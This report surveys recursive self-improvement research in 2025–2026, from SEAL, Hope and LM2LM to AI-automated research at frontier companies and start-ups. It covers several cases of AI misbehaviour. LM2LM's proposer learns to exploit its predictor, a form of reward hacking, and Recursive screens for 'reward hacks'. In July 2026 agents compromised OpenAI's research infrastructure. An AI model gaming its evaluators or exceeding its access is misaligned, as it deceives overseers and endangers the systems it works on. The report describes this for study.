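*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that gives a model some control over how its own weights change. The model writes a "self-edit", which consists of text to train on and, in some tasks, training settings. SEAL comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the US Army and Air Force paid for part of the research.

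SEAL has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. A short training run on the passage and this list turns the weights θ into new weights θ′:

θ′ = train(θ, self-edit)

The changed model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and the share of correct answers is the self-edit's score. To save time, the training adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

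The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the inner loop tests each self-edit three times, which makes 750 trials. The researchers keep the best self-edit for each passage and train the model to write more like it. They ran two rounds of this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly after learning either one passage at a time or 200 passages together.

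| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and its own text, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and text by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and its own text, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After the outer loop, a small model wrote slightly better training text for itself than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 did. But the outer loop's gain fell from 7.3 points for single passages to 2.8 for 200 passages together. The wording of the instruction mattered at least as much as the outer loop. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model to rewrite each passage in several ways, it scored 49.4% before any outer loop, already above SEAL's 47.0%. Two rounds of the outer loop raised the score to 55.6%.

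In a second experiment, a smaller model chose settings for learning visual puzzles from a few examples. It could decide whether to add rotated or resized copies of the examples, how many times to train on them and how large each adjustment to the weights should be. It solved the puzzle in 20% of attempts before the outer loop and 72.5% (29 of 40) after it. The researchers had selected the eight puzzles because the model could solve them with the right settings. With the best settings chosen by people, it solved all eight.

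SEAL is also prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older knowledge when new training changes some of the weights that hold it. When the model learned one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell. SEAL scores a self-edit only on the new passage, so an edit can get the highest score even if it makes the model worse at something else.

This is a serious problem for any hybrid that changes weights. Zweiger and colleagues measured the damage by retesting every earlier passage after each update, which takes 36 tests for eight passages and 5,050 for 100. A general-purpose model has far more than 100 skills, and nobody has a complete list of them. Zweiger and colleagues suggested penalising self-edits that harm earlier tasks, but had not tried it. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage, and most text comes without them.

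Cheong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the model more freedom. It wrote the instruction for producing the training text as well as the text itself, and chose some of the training settings. One version of the system also kept an archive of earlier instructions. With the archive, the model's score peaked at 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best instruction written by people. (The passage itself was not part of the training text here, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table.)

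In both versions, the instructions soon became very similar to one another, and the archive could speed this up. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive worked much better, probably because it gives rarely used agents a higher chance of selection. Cheong and colleagues showed the model only the two best and two worst instructions each time and gave no reward for trying something new.

### An architecture that learns how to update itself

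SEAL updates a model through separate training runs. By contrast, *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) presents an architecture called Hope, whose weights change as it reads. The team, most of whom work at Google, compares today's language models to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones. A model retains what it learned in training and can use the text in front of it, but it doesn't add anything from that text to its long-term memory.

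In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the attention mechanism relates each word to the others and responds to every new word. The feed-forward blocks, which hold much of the model's lasting knowledge, don't change after training. Hope adds a range of speeds between these extremes by using a chain of feed-forward blocks, each with its own update interval. One block might change after every 500 words, another after 5,000 and a third after 50,000.

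Behrouz and colleagues expect this to reduce forgetting. When a fast block overwrites something, a slower block may still hold it. The slower block can also help set the values the fast one restarts from, so lost knowledge can return.

Hope's other component learns its own update rule. It contains several small memories, and in the simplest case each is a table of numbers M that changes like this:

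M(new) = M(old) × (αI − η k kᵀ) − η ∇L

Here k is the model's internal representation of the current input, and I is the identity matrix (multiplying M by it leaves M unchanged). L is the memory's error on the current input, and ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. η is the step size of each update, and α sets how much of the old content stays.

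In ordinary training, people set the step size, η, and how much to retain, α. In Hope, some of the memories compute both from the current input, and others produce the values that the memories should learn. All the memories change by the same rule, so what the model has read affects how it learns from what it reads next.

Hope modifies itself only within narrow limits. People wrote the formula, and ordinary training sets the starting values of every memory. Hope also has no step that compares an old version with a new one and discards the worse. Each update reduces an internal error measured against targets the model produced itself, but that doesn't guarantee the model becomes more useful. Hope therefore has the self-modifying half of a hybrid, and someone would have to add the tests from outside.

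Behrouz and colleagues tested the design on two versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights. They made the feed-forward blocks update at different speeds and trained the modified models on another 15 billion tokens (words or parts of words). An unmodified Llama received the same extra training. The models then had to sort text into categories that arrived in stages, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. The Hope versions were the most accurate on all three sets of text, beating both the ordinary Llama with examples in its prompt and earlier methods designed to limit forgetting. Because the conversion changed the feed-forward blocks, these results are better evidence for memory at several speeds than for the learned update rule.

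*VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the update rule to models that process images. Unrestricted self-modification made the system unstable, and *VisionHOPE* fixed this with a scheme that controls the step size. Instability is a natural risk in this design because a bad update can also damage the memory that sets the size of the next one.

### Predicting the result of a training run

Researchers at Amazon and four American universities looked for a way to judge most changes to a model's architecture or training method without a new training run. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, wanted to use reinforcement learning to teach one model to suggest better ways of training others. This requires a score for every suggestion. Training a model with 486 million weights once takes about 45 hours on a B200, a leading Nvidia chip. Lin and colleagues estimated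 that 25,600 suggestions would take

25,600 × 45 = 1,152,000 chip-hours

and cost more than $16 million.

Their system, LM2LM, replaces most of the runs with predictions. A proposer, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, reads about a small model and past experiments on it, then suggests a change, for instance to how the step size shrinks during training. A predictor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, estimates the gain:

gain = b − ℓ

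Here b is the small model's error in predicting unseen text under the usual training method, and ℓ is its error after the change. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, writes the code for the few suggestions that the team tests.

The predictor starts with the results of 100 real training runs in its prompt. The proposer first learns from the predicted gains. Then the researchers run the suggestions that the predictor rates most highly and add the measured results to the predictor's prompt. They did this three times, for 100 further runs. In the same period, the proposer learned from about 24,600 suggestions, nearly all of which were never run.

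Lin and colleagues then tested the proposer with real training runs on tasks that were new to it. They measured error in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. On models that write from left to right, as most language models do, the trained proposer's suggestions reduced the error by an average of 0.0171, or 1.28%. Suggestions from GPT-6 Sol, which had the results of 300 real experiments in its prompt, reduced it by 0.0062. Before training, the proposer's suggestions had increased the error by an average of 0.0079. Training cut the share of harmful suggestions from 70% to 39% on these models, and from 60% to 8% on diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in several passes.

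The average gain was 0.0676 on small Qwen3 models but 0.0074 on OLMo-3, and on NanoChat the suggestions made results slightly worse. When Lin and colleagues removed the whole Qwen3 family from the proposer's training, its average gain on Qwen3 was still 0.0537, against 0.0216 for GPT-6 Sol with past results, so some of what the proposer learned was general. But Qwen3's usual training method also seems to have been easy to improve, since GPT-6 Sol gained 0.0202 there without any past results.

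The predictor needs results from real runs to stay useful. In a version without new results, it put two suggestions in the right order 72% of the time early in training but only 37% of the time by the end, which is worse than guessing. The proposer had learned to make suggestions that the predictor overrated. One of these changed how much text NanoChat processed between updates. The predictor forecast a clear gain, but the change made results worse in real runs, and it grew from 30% to 79% of the proposer's NanoChat suggestions. In the full system, the researchers ran seven suggestions of this kind, and five did harm. Such changes then fell to 8% of the proposer's NanoChat suggestions. With corrections like this, the predictor's accuracy was still 61% at the end.

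Choosing which suggestions to run also matters. With the same number of runs, testing randomly chosen suggestions instead of the highest-rated ones reduced the average gain from 0.0171 to 0.0108. WMRL, another 2026 system, also uses a language model as the predictor but corrects its estimates against real runs at every training step.

LM2LM changes the weights of a model, the proposer, so that it becomes better at improving models. This is closer to recursive self-improvement than AlphaEvolve's faster code, but nobody used the proposer's suggestions to train its own successor. The proposer has 27 billion weights, while the models in the final tests had between 115 million and 486 million. LM2LM also relied on two OpenAI models to predict results and write code.

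### What one trial costs

The four systems differ greatly in how much it costs to test a change and how far the score can be trusted.

| System | What changes | One trial | Reliability of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including some that train Gemini | Compiling and running a program | High for speed and correctness, if the evaluator is sound |
| SEAL | Weights, through training text the model writes | 30–45 seconds on two chips | Fair for the new passage; does not cover lost skills |
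| Hope | Memories inside the model, as it reads | No separate trial; a new design needs a training run | Internal error only |
| LM2LM | Training methods of small models, and the proposer's weights | About 14 chip-hours for a real run; a few cents for a prediction | High for a real run at that size; 61% of pairs in the right order for a prediction |

SEAL's 750 trials took about six hours on two chips, which a university group could afford. LM2LM's 200 real runs took 2,758 chip-hours and cost about $200 each. Adding the predictions brought the cost of the data to $40,100, compared with $60,000 for 300 real runs without predictions. Training the proposer brought the total to $56,100.

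These runs were cheap only because the models were small. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text, and larger models need more text. LM2LM's proposer has 27 billion weights, about 56 times as many as the 486-million-weight model that took 45 chip-hours to train. Training a model of that size on 56 times as much text would take about 3,100 times as many chip-hours, or 139,000. At the price Lin and colleagues paid, that is about $2 million per trial. A group with $40,000 could run 200 trials on small models but couldn't afford even one at this size.

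Researchers therefore use shorter or smaller trials. The system in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, which evolves optimisation programs that learn, trains each candidate for five passes over its practice problems and only the final winner for 20. But such trials can give misleading results. In one version of LM2LM, a change to the way OLMo-3 combines information from different words cut the error by 1.43% in the run that tested it. On other OLMo-3 models, the same change raised the error by 0.0164 on average. Researchers have to confirm a promising change at full size before relying on it, and only groups that can afford full-size runs can do so.

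Small gains are also hard to tell from chance. Two runs of the same training method differ slightly, and on NanoChat no system beat the usual method by more than about twice that normal variation. Averaging four runs halves the random error but takes four times as much compute. A company looking for improvements of 1% may need many repeats.

The savings also depend on the size of the training bill. Making training 1% cheaper saves $1 million on a $100 million run and $600 on a $60,000 one. A company with a large training bill can therefore justify a much longer search for the same percentage gain. It also controls the chips, schedulers and training code that the improvement applies to.

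Prediction narrows this gap for small models, since a start-up or a well-funded university group could afford the $56,100 that LM2LM cost. It helps less with the largest models, because LM2LM's predictor became worse than guessing without fresh results from real runs, and each of those results could cost millions of dollars for a frontier model.

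## Frontier companies automating their own research

Frontier companies, which train the most capable general models, are among the few organisations that can afford full-size training runs. At these companies, language models now write most of the code, run many of the experiments and help to train their successors. A company that works this way is itself a hybrid, much larger than the systems described so far. Its models propose and make changes to training, tests show which changes help, and the company uses those changes to train its next model. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it relies on people to choose what to try, judge which results to trust and decide when to train a new model.

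OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures in 2026 about automating their own research. Most of the figures concern how much of the work the models do. It is much harder to measure whether the models improve faster as a result.

### Which parts of research the models do

OpenAI classified its coding agents' work using six phases of AI research defined by Epoch AI, a research institute: deciding what to work on, designing an idea or a system, building the code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. The agents' output grew in every phase between January and August 2026.

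Frontier companies have automated building software further than other parts of their research. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026. Agents are less reliable on the hardest engineering. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model.

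Anthropic's engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so review became a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website.

Agents also monitor training runs and repair them. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, according to Udinmwen. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. Anthropic chose this example, so it shows what Claude can do but may not be typical.

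An agent with enough access to repair research systems can also damage them. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

Communication has changed partly because researchers now ask agents for help they used to get from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for people whose experiments weren't working, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Agents also report back when they need a decision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

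Analysis and design are harder to assess, because researchers often disagree about what to try next. Anthropic built a test from 129 moments, in work sessions from January to March 2026, when one of its researchers took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

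Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that Claude is getting better at spotting a poor next step.

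In another experiment, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic scored solutions by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

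However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents in the earlier coding experiments had a similar weakness, improving a lot on the test they practised on but only a little elsewhere. Claude can evidently design good experiments when it has a score to aim at, but much of the work of training a frontier model has no such score until someone invents one.

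OpenAI's researchers described a similar limit when the company interviewed them for its November report. They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". According to The Rundown AI, they said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

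People still play their largest role in deciding what to work on. In August, high-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. Measuring by text somewhat exaggerates the gap between planning and other work, because dropping a project takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says plainly that its people set the research priorities.

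Anthropic answers the objection that the remaining part, choosing good problems, matters most. It argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude already does much of that work. Even if Claude never learned to choose problems well, each researcher could direct far more work than before.

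The argument is right about how much of the labour is routine, but the choice of experiments may matter more than it implies. Lin and colleagues lost more than a third of their gain when they picked trials at random. A company whose trials cost millions of dollars each can run far fewer of them, so choosing well matters more.

### How much agents finish on their own

OpenAI reported in September that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. By October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

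An agent-workday measures only running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a mistaken approach adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem, so 5.7 agent-workdays don't equal the work of 5.7 extra researchers. Spending figures don't measure results either. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computation a day on agents in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices outside customers pay. Heavy users spent up to $23,000 a day, by Udinmwen's account.

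Success rates are more useful. The Rundown AI gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed a delegated task with no help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the rise may come from their better sense of what agents can do. OpenAI's September report used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks with a clear outcome. In the six months it covered, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

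Human corrections matter a great deal in a long project. Suppose a project consists of five tasks of two to four hours, each dependent on the one before. If an agent has a 46% chance of completing each task, and the failures are independent, it will complete all five unaided about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). If a person corrects each failure before the next task starts, the same agent could still save a lot of work. This helps explain how researchers can rely on agents all day even though the agents fail more than half of the longer tasks.

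By Anthropic's measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A task counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person, so the 76% doesn't show that Claude is ahead of OpenAI's agents.

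Anthropic's broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The measure weights each task by the time a person would need for it, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The 26% is much lower than Claude's share of the code because an engineer who directs Claude step by step still leads the task, even if Claude writes every line. The share of work Claude leads is more relevant to recursive self-improvement than its share of the code, though humans still supervise the work that Anthropic counts as led by Claude.

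The companies choose these definitions and apply them to their own work. When OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, Gear Live (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary, described its methods and said that companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further, with a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations in the company and give them access to internal data.

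The companies may publish impressive figures for publicity, but they have also published warnings with them. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the September data came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a call for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### From more code to more research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic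 would hardly have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes were useful but did not save four years of labour.

Faster coding also speeds up research only to the extent that coding was holding it back. If coding takes up a share s of the work, and agents make it c times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/c)

By Amdahl's law, the time spent on the parts of a job that aren't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. A researcher who spends half the day coding, and whose coding becomes 8 times as fast, works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would work only twice as fast.

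Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, nevertheless argued that the eightfold rise implies a large gain. The formula above assumes that every project needs the same amount of code as before, so the amount of code rises only as fast as the number of finished projects, and in this example it could not have more than doubled. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers have changed how they work, for instance by testing in code many ideas that they would once have dropped. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, and found that a researcher's effective output then more than doubled in all the economic models in the analysis.

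Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Kwa's argument is weakest on how much the extra lines of code are worth. One reader replied that a company might use easily produced code to test many more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. In that case, most of the additional code would contribute little. Anthropic also has doubts about quantity as a measure, so the eightfold figure doesn't establish how much faster research has become.

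Anthropic and OpenAI have also surveyed their researchers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could with no AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, but found large gains plausible. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If that was the most they would give up, a team at 60% of its size with agents would be worth as much as the full team without them. This implies a gain of about 1.7 times per person (1/0.6), well below the median of 4 in Anthropic's poll.

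The two questions aren't equivalent, and people answer both kinds badly. In its own survey about AI use, METR (2026) named respondents' difficulty with complex questions about quantities as the most severe problem with surveys. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey was too small, too coarse and too poorly framed to show much about the overall level of risk.

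A controlled trial would be better. Researchers could let developers use AI on randomly chosen tasks, forbid it on the rest and compare the times. METR ran such trials, but by February 2026 it had found that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate the gain. Timing had also become unreliable because some developers ran several agents at once. METR thought AI probably sped developers up more than it had in early 2025, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

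Even a correct productivity figure would not show how much faster models improve, because research also needs chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would require staff to be roughly 40 times as productive, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that making staff work 5 times as fast would be enough.

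Suppose that when people work L times faster, overall progress speeds up by a factor of L^a. Anthropic's estimate then implies that a is about 0.19, and Redwood's that it is about 0.43. A fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 under Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 under Redwood's. Two people who fully trusted the survey could therefore still disagree about whether Anthropic was improving its models a little faster or almost twice as fast.

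Compute also affects the other common measures. In August 2026 OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Use of agents had grown over that period, but so had OpenAI's supply of chips, which would have allowed more experiments even without more use of agents.

In August, OpenAI introduced security restrictions on where people could run GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, the computing power devoted to models of that class fell by 59.2%. Work on other models quickly expanded to use about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments ready. If so, agents that produce even more ideas and code will add less to progress unless they also help people choose which experiments to run.

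### Whether models are improving faster

The most direct test is to measure each new model's abilities and see whether scores are rising faster than before. METR staff applied this test at Anthropic, where they worked from August to October 2026. They also interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

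The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

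The scores of newer internal models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that one could argue this from public models alone.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the rate would have risen to about 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not explain the change. It was much less sure of the 80% figure, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025.

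Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Nobody attributes that acceleration mainly to AI doing the research. Another new training method could speed up progress again, so a faster trend alone doesn't prove that AI caused it. However, METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, and nearly all of it falls after the earlier acceleration, so Anthropic's recent progress is fast even for the reasoning-model period.

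The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the benchmarks consist largely of tasks with clear answers, the kind agents do best, so progress on research with vaguer goals could be slower. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

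Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would show whether the gains are likely to continue. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on the company for access and acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

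Anthropic's public statements have been less alarming than its private ones. Its public risk report in August described a significant gain in research speed from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it gave readers the impression that the figure was comfortably below 2.

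The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a large enough acceleration of research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the later assessment as a sign that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted evidence.

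## Start-ups, universities and Chinese laboratories

Small groups built most of the self-rewriting agents described earlier, and by late 2026 a run of ELITE cost about $8. To lead the field, such a group would have to turn its methods into better models before the frontier companies did, using a fraction of their computing power. Several start-ups are trying, and investors have given them billions of dollars.

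### Recursive Superintelligence

Eight researchers founded Recursive Superintelligence to build AI that improves itself. According to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026), they include Richard Socher, former head of AI research at the software company Salesforce; Yuandong Tian from Meta; and Jeff Clune, Josh Tobin and Tim Shi from OpenAI. Clune, who also works at the University of British Columbia, co-wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. So did four of the company's employees, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of its investors. In May 2026 the company had fewer than 30 employees, more than $650 million in funding and a valuation above $4 billion. Socher said the company would need years to build what its founders intended.

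*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) reported in July that the founders were guarded about their exact method. In June, Recursive had published an outline and some results in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). The company's system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. It follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Before it accepts a gain, it checks for chance variation and for "reward hacks", changes that raise the score without doing the job.

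Recursive tried the system on three public tests:

| Test | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| NanoChat: error of a small language model after five minutes' training on one chip, in bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT Speedrun: time needed to train a small language model to a set error | 79.7 s | 77.5 s |
| SOL-ExecBench: how close 235 low-level chip programs come to the hardware's limit, which counts as 1 | 0.699 | 0.754 |

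The NanoChat result is the most impressive. The previous best came from several dozen people working with hundreds of agents. Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from that solution before averaging its score over ten runs. LM2LM's suggestions had made NanoChat slightly worse. Recursive's best solutions combined changes to many parts of the model and its training, which may be why they did better.

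In a second NanoChat experiment, the system started from a plain, untuned transformer and cut the error from 1.059 to 0.9344, again beating the community's best. Recursive acknowledges that the language models in its system may have been trained on many of the public techniques. Some of this gain may therefore come from recombining other people's ideas.

Socher later said in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026) that the system could "outperform years of human optimization". On the NanoGPT test, which people had worked on for two years, it saved 2.2 seconds, or just under 3%. Recursive had also picked tests with quick, clear scores, where automated search works best.

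In October the company released its first model, a coding model called Flint that runs on a laptop. Anyone may download and alter its weights. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says the research system, now named the Eureka Machine, helped develop nearly every part of the model in under four months. The search for an architecture began with a design that had 35 billion weights and used 3 billion of them for each token. It ended with one that has 40 billion weights but runs faster because it uses 2.5 billion per token.

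After Flint was trained, the Eureka Machine looked for ways to store the model's weights in less memory. Against common practice, it cut the output layer to 4 bits per number, then retrained the compressed model to recover the lost accuracy. The compressed model scored within 0.7 points of the uncompressed one. The system also wrote code to run Flint on Apple and Nvidia chips. Constantin (2026) reported in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* that Nvidia found this code made Flint 55% faster on one of its machines. Nvidia is an investor in Recursive, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

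Flint leads models of its size and type on coding tests, but Recursive warns that it may need more guidance than the larger closed models. In the longer term, Recursive wants a research process that improves with each model it produces. Flint's scores can't show whether that is happening. To show that it is, Recursive would have to put Flint or a successor inside the Eureka Machine and demonstrate that the machine then made larger gains from the same starting point.

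Recursive also has to buy computing power, and in July it agreed to spend $410 million over several years with Amazon's cloud business. One full training run for a 27-billion-weight model would cost about $2 million by the estimate given earlier, so the contract would pay for about 200 runs. Models like Flint are much cheaper to train, because the computation depends mainly on the weights in use for each token. A start-up can run many experiments at that scale, but it can't be sure that the results will hold for frontier models.

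Other start-ups have raised more. *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reported that companies working on recursive self-improvement had raised over $3 billion in six months. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, a leading developer of the Go program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion. Discovery Loop, co-founded by Google DeepMind's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised $1 billion. Many of these companies had no product and only 20 or 30 staff, and by October none had closed the self-improvement loop. Most of the founders came from frontier companies and know how those companies train models, but their start-ups can't match the frontier companies' spending.

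### Sakana AI's case for limited resources

Sakana AI, the Tokyo start-up behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, opened a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in June 2026. The company argues that limited computing power can be an advantage. Japan has a lot of it by world standards but much less than the largest American companies, so its researchers must find ways to learn more from each trial. Sakana expects evolutionary search to provide them, and wants gains that accumulate within "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets".

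Sakana's best evidence is ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program from 2025 that evolves other programs. It filters out candidates that are too similar to earlier ones and adjusts which programs it builds on as it runs. Sakana reports that ShinkaEvolve solved hard optimisation problems with only 150 trials. It also found a new way to spread work evenly across the parts of mixture-of-experts models, such as Flint.

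Sakana's ALE-Agent, which beat 804 human participants in a programming contest in 2025, fits the argument less well. Sakana presents the win as showing that learning from failures works better than using more computation, but it also describes the agent as relying on "massive inference-time scaling", which means using a great deal of computation while working on a problem.

Needing fewer trials helps most when each trial is expensive, but at $2 million each, 150 trials would still cost $300 million. A national programme might afford that, but most laboratories could not. Frontier companies can also use efficient methods, and Sakana plans to publish its work openly. A company with a hundred times the computing power could then run the same search a hundred times, or run it on much larger models. Sakana would keep a lead only if extra trials added little, or if the larger companies ignored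 its methods.

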